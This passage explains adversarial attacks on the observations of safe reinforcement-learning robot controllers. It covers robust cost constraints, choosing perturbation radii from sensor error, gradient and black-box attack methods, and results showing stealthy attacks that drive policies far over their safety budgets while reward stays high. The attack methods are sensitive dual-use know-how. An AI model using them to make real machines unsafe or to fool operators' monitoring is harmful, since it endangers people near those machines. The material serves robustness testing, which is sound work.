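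$$\min(p,q) \text{ from L}, \qquad 1-\max(p,q) \text{ from R}.$$

Always steering right earns 1 from state L and 0 from state R, and always steering left does the opposite. No policy earns 1 from both. Choosing the direction with a fair coin earns 0.5 from each, and no deterministic policy earns that much from both.

The same example shows what happens to the budget. If L and R are equally likely, the expected number of collisions is

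$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \max(p,q) - \min(p,q)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With a budget of 0.1, no policy satisfies the robust constraint, although a policy with accurate observations would never collide. If the robot can also stop, at no cost and for no reward, the problem has a solution, but the robot can steer at most a fifth of the time, and its guaranteed reward falls from 1 to 0.1. No training method can improve on this, because the observation no longer contains the information the robot needs. When a robust policy barely moves, the cause may be the set of errors it has to defend against rather than the training.

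The lack of a policy that is best from every starting state matters less in constrained problems. The budget already averages over a distribution of starting states, so even without an adversary the best constrained policy generally depends on that distribution. If the states and actions are finite, the starting distribution is fixed, and at least one memoryless policy satisfies the robust constraint, then some memoryless policy maximizes the worst-case reward among those that satisfy it. Such a policy exists because the worst-case reward and cost change continuously with the policy's probabilities, and the memoryless policies that satisfy the constraint form a closed and bounded set. Finding it can still be very hard.

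### What memory adds

Suppose the robot in the example also observes the obstacle one step earlier, from a position where the sensor cannot confuse left with right. A policy that stores this observation avoids every collision, while a memoryless policy that has to steer still causes at least 0.5 expected collisions.

*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) studies policies and adversaries that can both use the past. It proves that memory does not guarantee a policy that is best from every starting state. The one-step example also illustrates this, since it has no past to remember. For a fixed starting distribution, a best policy with memory does exist, and it is part of an equilibrium in which neither the policy nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own strategy.

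Giving both the policy and the adversary memory can hurt the policy or help it. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, the policy's expected reward is 0.25 if both sides are memoryless and 0 if both have memory, because the adversary can then adapt its false reports to the policy's first action. In a short version of the Atari game Freeway, the policy's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with both sides memoryless and 0.817 with memory on both sides. The policy with memory used past observations to detect manipulation. For the adversary to have any effect in Freeway, the researchers had to start the game from one of two screens that the adversary could make the policy confuse, because a fixed sequence of actions was optimal from the standard start, and false observations cannot harm a policy that ignores its observations.

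Their algorithm splits each time step in two, with the adversary selecting the observation in the first half and the policy selecting the action in the second. This turns the problem into a known type of game in which one player sees the true state and the other does not. A solver then computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and tightens them until the gap is below a chosen tolerance. The largest random test game had a depth of 10, four actions per step and 3.1 million states, and solving it took 2,200 seconds on one processor core. Increasing the depth by two steps multiplies the time by roughly 20 to 30. An episode of Car-Run has 200 steps and continuous states, so it is far too large to solve exactly.

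Zhang and colleagues and Kaplowitz and colleagues both consider only reward. The "constrained" games in the second paper restrict which actions a player may choose and have no cost budget. The negative results also hold with cost constraints if the objective is worst-case reward, since a problem without cost is a constrained problem in which every policy meets the budget. The solver is harder to extend because it needs a single payoff that one side maximises and the other minimises. One could fix a weight $\lambda$ and solve the game with payoff $r - \lambda c$. The value of this game plus $\lambda\kappa$ is an upper limit on the reward that any robustly safe policy can guarantee. But the resulting policy need not meet the budget, since the adversary may cause less cost than it could to reduce the reward further.

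### Which coordinates can err

A single radius for all coordinates suits few real machines, which usually have some inputs that are wrong by centimetres and others that are exact. A goal position from a stored map or the controller's own last command may have no error at all, unless an attacker can write to the controller's memory. A better specification gives each coordinate its own limit,

$$|\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon_i,$$

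with $\epsilon_i = 0$ for the inputs that cannot err.

Errors in coordinates that come from the same measurement are linked. If the policy receives both its position and its distance from a wall, and the software computes the distance from the position, a 5 cm position error changes both. Separate limits would allow the position to shift toward the wall while the distance grows, which this system can never produce. It is better to perturb the position and recompute the distance. The same applies to a heading given as a sine and a cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. Including impossible combinations is safe but may make the policy much more cautious than necessary.

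A fixed limit can also be too narrow. A range sensor facing a glass door one metre away may report its maximum range, an error of several metres that no sensible $\epsilon$ covers. The set $B(s)$ can include this reading as well as the ordinary errors, because it doesn't have to be a small region around $s$. It can also be larger in states where the sensor is known to perform badly.

### Choosing a norm

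The maximum norm suits independent sensors that each have their own error limit. The Euclidean norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so a large error in one coordinate reduces the error allowed in the others.

The same radius permits very different errors under the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. With $d$ coordinates, a perturbation of $\epsilon$ in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the 33 numbers in the ant's body state, a maximum-norm radius of 0.025 allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.144. A policy that is safe for a maximum-norm radius of 0.025 is also safe for a Euclidean radius of 0.025, but the reverse does not necessarily hold. The Euclidean radius of 500 that Kaplowitz and colleagues use in Freeway is large, but it amounts to only 2.73 grey levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly over the whole screen.

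The Euclidean norm is also easy to misuse with sensor noise. If all 33 coordinates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical error vector has a length of about $5.7\sigma$, and fewer than one in 10,000 is shorter than $3\sigma$. A Euclidean radius of $3\sigma$ therefore excludes nearly all of these errors, even though it looks generous to someone used to single sensors.

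### Converting sensor errors into a radius

Consider a range sensor with a standard deviation of 2 cm and a range of 5 m. Three standard deviations are 6 cm. If the software divides the distance by 5 m before passing it to the policy, the error in the policy's units is

$$\frac{0.06\ \text{m}}{5\ \text{m}} = 0.012.$$

A radius of 0.05 in the same units is 25 cm, or 12.5 standard deviations. A policy that fails at this radius may still be adequate with this sensor, so a test at 0.012 would be more informative.

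The result depends on how the software scales the input. The last row of the table is based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.8 m for the distances seen in training.

| Scaling of the distance | 6 cm in the policy's units | Meaning of $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Metres, unscaled | 0.06 | 5 cm |
| Divided by the range, giving 0 to 1 | 0.012 | 25 cm |
| Mapped to the interval from −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 12.5 cm |
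| Divided by the standard deviation in training | 0.075 | 4 cm |

The same published radius can thus mean anything from 4 cm to 25 cm, so a policy that survives 0.05 in one paper is not necessarily more robust than one that fails at 0.025 in another. Scaling by the training data makes comparison especially hard, because two policies trained on the same robot can end up with different scales. Within a single unscaled vector, a radius of 0.05 could mean 5 cm of position, 0.05 m/s of speed and almost 3 degrees of heading. Anyone who reports a radius should also give the physical size of the error and the scaling.

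Three standard deviations may also be too few. If the errors are Gaussian and independent, 99.7% of single readings fall within this limit, but the chance that at least one reading falls outside it in an episode of 200 is 42%. Reducing this chance to 1% requires a limit of about 4.06 standard deviations, which is 8.1 cm, or 0.016 of the sensor's range.

This chance also shows what a bounded guarantee is worth when the noise has no bound. Up to the first reading outside the limit, the noise is an allowed adversary. After it, the cost can be anything up to the maximum for the episode. Therefore

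$$\text{expected cost} \le \text{worst-case cost within the limit} + q \times \text{maximum episode cost},$$

where $q$ is the chance of at least one reading outside. With a maximum episode cost of 200 and $q = 0.01$, the second term is 2, so a policy with a budget of 5 needs a worst-case cost of at most 3 within the limit. With $q = 0.42$, the second term is 84 and the guarantee is worthless. The inequality is pessimistic, since a robot usually recovers from a single bad reading, but it makes clear that one has to choose the limit for a whole episode.

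Real errors are often not Gaussian, so it is safer to record the sensor's readings alongside those of a more accurate instrument, under the conditions of use, and set the limit from the largest errors observed. The recording should also show any constant offset. If a sensor reads 3 cm too far on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a limit at three standard deviations must be 9 cm rather than the 6 cm it would be without the offset.

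### Errors that are linked over time

The usual set doesn't restrict how the error changes between steps. With a limit of 25 cm, a distance can be 25 cm too long at one step and 25 cm too short at the next. Few sensors behave like that. A miscalibrated sensor has the same offset all day, and a position estimate drifts slowly. An attacker may also prefer gradual changes. *TCRL* gives the example of someone who takes over a warehouse robot's positioning signal and slowly increases the offset until the robot enters a hazardous area.

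The paper describes such errors with a temporally coupled set. Let $p_t$ be the perturbation at step $t$. The change from one step to the next must satisfy

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}_t, \qquad \bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The permitted change grows after every step with a non-zero perturbation and never shrinks. Starting from no perturbation, with a permitted change of 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction reaches 0.01, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.051 in the first four steps and 0.36 by the tenth. The rule therefore needs a separate limit on the total perturbation. *TCRL* does describe its attacker as staying within an ordinary norm ball, but its appendix projects the perturbed observation onto a ball around the true state whose radius is the growing $\bar{\epsilon}_t$. These are different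 sets, and anyone who reproduces the attack has to choose between them.

If the ordinary limit also applies, linking the errors over time can't make the adversary stronger, because the norm ball already contains every constant offset and slow drift of the same size. *TCRL* nevertheless reports that a simulated ball, trained against the maximum-cost attack in the Run task, had a cost of 4.6 under that attack and 29.3 under a temporally coupled one. Either the coupled attack exceeded the original limit, or the maximum-cost attack was far from the worst case within it. The speeding car above shows how the latter could happen.

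When errors are coupled across time steps, the adversary's options depend on its previous perturbation and the true state. Its problem is still a Markov decision process if the state includes $p_{t-1}$ and $\bar{\epsilon}_t$, but the worst-case perturbation rule is then no longer a function of $s$ alone. The worst-case cost operator in *TCRL* omits these variables and takes the maximum over the ordinary ball at every step. If the coupled perturbations stay inside that ball, the operator's exact solution is an upper bound on their cost, though possibly a loose one.

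For many sensors, the simpler rule that $\|p_t\| \le \epsilon$ and $\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \delta$ is enough, with $\delta$ taken from the measured drift. If a range sensor drifts by 1 cm per minute and gives ten readings per second, its error changes by only a third of a centimetre during a 200-step episode. One can then treat the error as constant and test the policy with a series of fixed offsets, which requires no optimisation.

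### Random or worst-case errors

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the state-adversarial model describes natural sensor noise as well as attacks. The right safety requirement depends on which of these a machine faces. If an attacker could reach the data stream, the cost should stay within the budget even under the worst adversary. If ordinary sensor error is the only concern, one can instead require that the expected cost stay within the budget under the measured distribution of errors. Running enough episodes with realistic noise estimates this expected cost directly, whereas testing an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, because a stronger attack might exist.

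The two requirements can differ greatly, as the Car-Run costs of 16.7 under random noise and 184 under attack showed. Independent noise rarely pushes every coordinate in a harmful direction at once. The car's body state has seven coordinates, so if each has one harmful direction, this happens at about one step in 128, and the noise at the next step usually undoes part of the damage.

Because of this cancellation, independent noise is also a poor test for a miscalibrated sensor, whose error is in the same direction at every step. Drawing one random offset at the start of each episode and adding independent noise to it at each step covers both kinds of error without assuming an attacker.

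## Attacking a trained policy to measure its weakness

A developer can test how observation errors affect a trained policy by attacking it in simulation. The developer freezes the policy's weights, runs a set of episodes with accurate observations, and repeats them from the same random seeds while an attacker alters the observations within a fixed perturbation radius. The rise in mean episode cost measures the attack's effect. If the cost under attack is far over budget, the policy is unsafe at that radius. A cost within budget doesn't prove that the policy is safe, because the attack may have been weak.

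### What each attack maximises

Liu and colleagues compared five attacks that share the same perturbation set. The simplest, random noise, draws each observation uniformly from $B(s)$ and needs no knowledge of the policy. Under the maximum norm, this noise changes each coordinate by half the radius on average, whereas an optimised attack usually pushes many coordinates to the limit. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* also tests noise that randomly sets the error in every coordinate to $-\epsilon$ or $+\epsilon$. This noise is a fairer comparison for an optimised attack because both use the full radius.

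The action-difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues developed for ordinary reinforcement learning, picks the observation that changes the policy's behaviour most:

$$\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big].$$

The policies in these experiments draw each component $i$ of the action from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ that does not depend on the observation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ then reduces to

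$$\sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\tilde{s}) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Because of the square, the attack gains as much from making a car brake as from making it accelerate by the same amount.

The variant restricted to risky states leaves the observation alone everywhere else:

$$\nu_{\text{AMAD}}(s) = \begin{cases} \nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) & \text{if } V_c^{\pi}(s) \ge \xi,\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

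Here $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$, and Liu and colleagues set the threshold $\xi$ so that a tenth of states reach it. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for ordinary reinforcement learning, where many attacks perturb all states alike even though a policy is more vulnerable in some states than in others.

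The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks use the critics, and so take account of what an action leads to:

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})}\big[Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Nothing in the maximum-reward objective refers to safety, since the attack relies on temptation.

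### The search for the worst observation

The optimised attacks all use a projected gradient search. For the maximum-cost attack, it works like this:

1. Start with the true state, $s^0 = s$, as the candidate observation.
2. Compute the action the policy would take on the candidate $s^k$, and the critic's cost estimate for taking that action in the true state $s^0$.
3. Differentiate this estimate through the critic and the policy, which gives the direction in which a small change to the observation raises the estimated cost.
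4. Move the candidate in that direction, clip each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its true value, and go back to step 2.

In one line, with step size $\eta$,

$$s^{k+1} = \text{Proj}_{B(s^0)}\Big[s^k + \eta\,\nabla_{s^k}\, Q_c^{\pi}\big(s^0, \pi(s^k)\big)\Big].$$

The maximum-reward attack replaces $Q_c^{\pi}$ with $Q_r^{\pi}$. The formula printed by Liu and colleagues has a minus sign before $\eta$, which would move the observation towards lower cost, so an implementation needs a plus sign instead. They allow up to 200 steps with $\eta = 0.05$ and stop early once neither the candidate nor the estimate changes much. One search takes under 10 milliseconds, so attacking 50 episodes of Car-Run (10,000 time steps) adds less than two minutes.

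The critic must evaluate the action in the true state, because the robot acts in that state. Suppose the robot is a car driving at 1.45 under a speed limit of 1.50. A reported speed of 1.50 makes a violation look closer, so a critic evaluated at the reported state would return a high cost, and the search would choose this observation. But a policy given 1.50 slows down. The harmful report is 1.40, which makes the policy accelerate, and the search finds it only if the critic scores the acceleration at the true speed of 1.45. Liu and colleagues give the more practical reason that the critic may be inaccurate in states not encountered in training.

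The action-difference attack cannot use a plain gradient search from the true state. The divergence there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and the search would not move. Liu and colleagues add random noise to each of the attack's 60 steps so that the search can leave that point.

The critics in these formulas belong to the unattacked policy, so each search assumes that observations will be accurate from the next step on. This amounts to one round of policy iteration in the attacker's decision problem, where the actions are observations. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of a decision rule and improving the rule. With an exact critic and an exact search, the maximum-cost attack never lowers the discounted cost, and the maximum-reward attack never lowers the discounted reward, but either can be much weaker than the worst possible attack. To get closer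 to the worst case, a tester can retrain the critic on episodes under attack, so that it estimates future cost with the attacker present, and then search again. The tester can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* does for attacks on reward.

### Results on undefended policies

The table gives the mean episode reward and, after the slash, the mean episode cost of PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues trained without a defence. Each figure averages 50 episodes from each of five training runs. The perturbation radius is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant, and the cost limit is 5.

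| Task | No attack | Random noise | Action difference | Action difference, riskiest states only | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.04 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 121 |
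| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

The maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks raised the cost to at least four times the limit in every task. The choice of attack matters most for the ant in Circle. Its cost stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 under random noise and both action-difference attacks, so a developer who used only these would have found almost nothing wrong with a policy whose cost can exceed 80.

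In both car tasks, the action-difference attack did less harm than random noise, although it changed the policy's actions far more. In Car-Run, the reward fell from 561 to 501, so the attack mostly slowed the car down, and a slower car doesn't break the speed limit. Random noise pushes the car over the limit at some moments, which adds to the cost. In Car-Circle, the reward fell to 181 and the cost averaged only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 24, so a minority of episodes must account for most of that cost.

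An attack that minimises reward keeps the robot safe for the same reason. Liu and colleagues tried one in the three Run tasks and in Ant-Circle. It cut the reward by 11% to 64%, and the cost never rose above its value without the attack. Jiang, Liu and Kong prove in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2024 conference paper, that an attack designed to lower reward is not guaranteed to break a safety constraint.

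The two drone tasks are different in that the action-difference attack caused more violations than random noise in both. This is probably because a drone has to keep its balance, so a large change of action in any direction is dangerous. In Drone-Circle, this attack was the most harmful of all.

The restricted version did less harm than random noise in Car-Run, Drone-Run and Car-Circle. It did more harm in the other tasks, though only slightly more for the ant. It perturbs about a tenth as many states as the noise does, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it is still a poor substitute for an attack that uses the critics.

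### Why maximising reward can cause more cost than maximising cost

The maximum-reward attack caused more cost than the practical maximum-cost attack with the same radius in Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, and the action-difference attack did so in Drone-Circle. For at least some of these policies, the maximum-cost attack as people run it therefore falls well short of the worst case. The theorem concerns discounted cost and the table shows undiscounted totals, but discounting is unlikely to reverse a gap as large as 39 against 89.

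One likely reason is that cost guides the attacker's search less well than reward does. When the robot is far enough inside its limits that one bad action followed by accurate observations would not lead to a violation, every available action has an estimated cost near zero, so the search has hardly any slope to follow. The reward critic has a slope almost everywhere, because driving a little faster earns a little more at every step. In a task where the extra reward lies beyond the safety limit, following that slope step after step takes the robot past the limit.

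Liu and colleagues point to the accuracy of the two critics. They also attacked the car with weighted mixtures of the two objectives. In Car-Circle, the resulting cost was 85 when the mixture was three parts cost to one part reward, 78 with equal parts, and 75 with one part cost to three parts reward. The standard deviations were 36 to 41, so the order of these figures means little. Attacking with the cost objective alone gave 39, so making the reward objective a quarter of the mixture roughly doubled the cost. Testing the mixtures takes little extra work, since they use the same critics and the same search.

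The other training methods in the paper's appendix support the explanation based on critic accuracy. FOCOPS, like PPO-Lagrangian, is on-policy and learns from fresh experience of the current policy, while SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO are off-policy and reuse old experience. SAC-Lagrangian also rewards the policy for acting randomly, with weight $\alpha$.

| Training method | Car-Run: clean reward | Cost under max-cost attack | Cost under max-reward attack | Car-Circle: clean reward | Cost under max-cost attack | Cost under max-reward attack |
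|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 184 | 184 | 447 | 39 | 89 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 27 | 25 | 304 | 31 | 49 |
| CVPO | 530 | 23 | 14 | 412 | 98 | 52 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 545 | 168 | 159 | 414 | 113 | 44 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 521 | 73 | 22 | 437 | 93 | 35 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 516 | 90 | 87 | 437 | 66 | 54 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, $\alpha = 0.0001$ | 435 | 42 | 15 | 370 | 84 | 53 |

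For CVPO and SAC-Lagrangian, the maximum-cost attack caused more cost than the maximum-reward attack in all ten comparisons, although two of the differences are small. Both methods need critics that take the action as an input in order to learn, whereas with PPO-Lagrangian only the attack uses such critics. Better cost critics in the off-policy methods would explain the pattern. The surprising strength of the maximum-reward attack may therefore reflect the critics trained alongside PPO-Lagrangian more than a general property of constrained policies.

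None of the training methods produced a policy that was safe under attack. The policies' clean costs were at most about 5, while the lowest cost in the attack columns is 14. The action-difference attack barely harmed the PPO-Lagrangian car in Circle but raised the CVPO car's cost there to 49, so one policy's resistance to an attack doesn't show that another policy will resist it.

Randomness in the policy did not protect it either. The SAC-Lagrangian policies with the largest $\alpha$ had the highest cost under the maximum-cost attack in both tasks, although the bounds in terms of total variation distance suggest that a noisier policy should be harder to attack. In Car-Run they were also the fastest of the four, which fits the earlier finding that cars driving close to the speed limit are easiest to push over it. But speed does not fully explain these costs. The CVPO car earned more reward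 than the FOCOPS car and three of the four SAC-Lagrangian cars, yet had a lower cost than any of them under the maximum-cost attack.

### Whether the reward hides the attack

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the expected reward. They argue that an operator can easily monitor how fast a machine is progressing, while a safety signal such as a collision may appear only when it is too late. The operator would therefore notice an attack that lowers performance but might miss one that maintains it.

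By this definition, the maximum-reward attack was stealthy in four of the six tasks. The reward rose by 11% in Car-Run, 4% in Drone-Run, 2% in Ant-Run and 24% in Ant-Circle, but fell from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. The maximum-cost attack was nearly as hard to notice in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, where it changed the reward by less than 2%, but the drops it caused in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle were just as obvious.

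A maximum-reward attack that lowers the reward has failed at its objective, since leaving the observations unchanged would have given a higher reward. The one-round approximation cannot be the only cause, because one round with an exact critic and an exact search cannot lower the discounted reward, and the 83% loss in Drone-Circle is too large for discounting to explain. The most likely cause is error in the reward critic. Searching for the action with the highest estimated reward favours actions that the critic overrates, which are often actions that were rare in its training data.

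The violations in these two tasks therefore don't confirm the theory of temptation. Lemma 1 covers only perturbed policies that earn more reward than the optimal constrained policy, but the drone earns 122 instead of 707 and leaves the safe strip because it is flying badly.

An operator could try to detect attacks that raise the reward by setting an upper limit on it as well as a lower one. Liu and colleagues reply that the upper limit is hard to choose, because people tend to investigate a vehicle that arrives late but not one that arrives early. In simulation, the reward is computed from the true state, but an operator would have to estimate it from sensors, possibly the same ones that the attacker controls, which could then show too much or too little progress. A developer testing a policy before release therefore has to measure the cost itself, from the true states.

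### How much the attacker needs to know

The action-difference attack needs the policy's gradients, and the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks also need its critics. A developer has the policy's weights and gradients and can use the strongest attacks available. If the critics no longer exist, the developer can train new ones by running the frozen policy in the simulator. An outsider usually has much less access. Someone who can only send inputs to the policy and record its actions can train a copy on these records and attack the copy, hoping that the same perturbations work on the original.

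Jiang and colleagues replace the cost critic with a safety rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on measurements over time. The logic gives each rule a robustness value, positive if the robot obeys the rule and negative if it does not. For the rule that the speed $v$ must always stay below 1.50, the value at each step is $1.50 - v$, and the value for the episode is the smallest of these. If the speeds in an episode are 1.40, 1.48 and 1.45, the robustness is 0.02. If one of those speeds were 1.55 instead, the robustness would be $-0.05$.

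The attacker looks for the observation that minimises the robustness of the safety rule at the next step. With full access, the attacker first uses a model of how the system moves to find the action that brings the next state closest to a violation, or furthest into one. It then searches within the perturbation radius for an observation that makes the policy take an action close to that one.

A margin guides an attack better than a cost that jumps from 0 to 1. The car driving at 1.40 breaks the limit only after several false observations in a row, so an attack guided by the cost critic may never start. But the first false observation already reduces the margin from 0.10 to 0.05, so an attack on the margin starts at once. However, the search looks only one step ahead, so it would miss an attack that has to increase the margin briefly before reducing it.

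Jiang and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the policy, the system's transition function, both, or neither. Even those who know neither have a lot of access, because all the attackers know the safety rule and can alter every sensor reading. Taken literally, the paper's definition of a successful attack applies the safety rule to the perturbed observations. A false reading of 1.55 would then count as speeding even if the car was driving at 1.45, so testers should apply the rule to the true states.

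In a longer journal version with the same title, Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026) extend the argument from policies trained on temporal-logic rules to other safe reinforcement learning methods. In *Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) infer the rules from data and identify the critical time intervals for applying the perturbations.

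### An attack learned from safe demonstrations

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* knows neither the safety rule nor the policy. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe operation and can run the same task in its own simulator. It uses these to learn a score for how far a state departs from safe behaviour, a model of how the robot moves, and a stand-in policy. It searches for perturbations using only these models, without querying the real policy, and then applies them to the real policy.

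The researchers attacked one policy in each of five settings, using three radii per policy and 50 episodes per radius. Four were undefended car and drone policies that Liu and colleagues had released, run in 300-step episodes with a cost of at most 1 per step. The fifth drove a car in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the cost is the number of steps above 10 km/h.

At the largest radius reported for each setting, the attack raised the mean cost from 0.1 to 257 in Car-Run, from 0 to 256 in Drone-Run, from 1.1 to 125 in Car-Circle, from 0.2 to 55 in Drone-Circle and from 0.01 to 12 in MetaDrive. It produced a higher cost than either kind of random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of setting and radius. The exceptions were Car-Run at a radius of 0.05, where the cost under attack was only 1.9, and Drone-Run at 0.05 and 0.10.

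At a radius of 0.10, the paper also reports results for an attacker that has the policy's gradients. As a control, it repeats that attack with scores learned from randomly shuffled labels, which contain no information about safety. The attack without access to the policy ran for 50 episodes, and the other rows are based on 20.

| Mean episode cost at radius 0.10 | Car-Run | Drone-Run | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle |
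|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Uniform random noise | 34.0 | 128.8 | 39.1 | 11.7 |
| Demonstration-guided attack, no access to the policy | 58.5 | 65.6 | 96.8 | 43.2 |
| Same kind of score, with the policy's gradients | 70.2 | 267.1 | 100.7 | 68.8 |
| Scores from shuffled labels, with the policy's gradients | 49.8 | 83.9 | 52.8 | 14.9 |

Random noise alone raised the cost of all four policies above 10. The drone's cost in Run reached 129, about twice its cost under the attack. The noise radius of 0.10 is large, twice the value Liu and colleagues used for the car and four times their value for the drone. But if a machine's real sensor errors are that large, its policy can incur high costs without any attacker.

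The last two rows help explain the failure in Drone-Run. With the real policy's gradients, the attack reached 267, so the learned score was good enough to guide it towards violations. The stand-in policy seems to have been the weak part, because perturbations that would mislead it often did not mislead the real policy in the same way. In Car-Circle, using the stand-in barely weakened the attack.

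Attacks using scores with no information about safety did more damage than random noise in three of the four tasks, probably because they push the policy in a fairly consistent direction, while independent noise tends to cancel out across steps. An attack that beats random noise may therefore have found nothing specific to safety, so a test with shuffled labels is a useful additional control.

The demonstration-guided attack also beat both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward attack in seven of the 15 combinations, including all three in MetaDrive. An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less, so in these cases the critic-based attacks missed more effective perturbations. These attacks ran for 60 updates, compared with up to 200 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, which may have weakened them.

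In MetaDrive, the reward stayed within 4% of its clean value, so the attack would have been hard to notice from performance alone. The paper cites Drone-Run as another case in which reward masks failing safety, because the reward rose from 829 to 964 as the radius increased. However, the policy's clean reward was 1,137, so the drone lost between 15% and 27% of its reward under attack, which gave some warning.

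The attack can also be built from recordings of a policy other than its target. In a further experiment on the car and drone tasks, the researchers recorded one policy's episodes and used them to attack another policy trained separately for the same task. Across 11 such pairs at three radii, the median ratio of the resulting cost to the cost with the target's own recordings was 1.03. In Car-Run, where the target's own recordings had failed to produce a working attack, using each policy's recordings against the other at a radius of 0.10 raised the cost from 4.9 to 102 in one case and from 0 to 130 in the other. The same experiment suggests that the main results somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness. With the target's own recordings, the attack beat random noise in 19 of these 33 cases (58%), compared with nine of 12 (75%) for the policies in the main experiment on the same tasks.

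## Reading the results of an attack test

An attack test gives a reward and a cost for each episode, with and without the attack. Liu and colleagues summarise these as two differences. The effectiveness of an attack $\nu$ on a policy $\pi$ is the increase in expected cost, and its stealthiness is the change in expected reward:

$$J_E = V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} - V_c^{\pi}, \qquad J_S = V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} - V_r^{\pi}.$$

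An attack counts as effective if $J_E > 0$ and stealthy if $J_S \ge 0$. Neither condition depends on the cost budget. In Car-Run, the action-difference attack on the riskiest states added 3.5 to the cost, which left the policies within their budget of 5. In Ant-Circle it added only 0.8, but this raised the mean cost from 4.5 to 5.3, which is over the budget. Episode costs in Ant-Circle had a standard deviation of 7 to 9, so the 0.8 increase could easily be chance. A reader therefore needs the cost under attack and the budget as well as the increase. Ratios are even less useful than increases. The maximum-cost attack multiplied the Car-Run cost by 1,150, mainly because the cost without an attack was only 0.16. In Drone-Run the cost without an attack was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

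### Episodes that end early

An episode's total cost depends on how often the robot breaks the rule and on how long the episode lasts. If an attack makes a drone crash, the count stops. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* therefore adds two measures. The termination rate is the share of episodes that the environment ends before the time limit. The per-step violation rate is

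$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $T_i$ is the number of steps it lasted.

For the drone in Circle, the per-step rate rose from 0.092 at a radius of 0.01 to 0.264 at 0.20, and the termination rate rose from 4% to 94%. The mean episode cost rose from 27 at a radius of 0.01 to 55 at 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10. A full episode of 300 steps at a rate of 0.092 has a total cost of about 28. The paper doesn't give episode lengths, but if episodes at a radius of 0.20 averaged 80 steps, their mean cost would be about 21. The larger perturbation would then have the lower total cost, even though the drone breaks the rule almost three times as often per step and rarely completes an episode. The total is lower at 0.20 than at 0.01 whenever the average episode at 0.20 is shorter than about 103 steps.

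The same thing may have happened in Liu and colleagues' Drone-Circle experiments, but they don't report termination rates. Their maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks removed most of the drone's reward, yet the costs were only 24 and 20.

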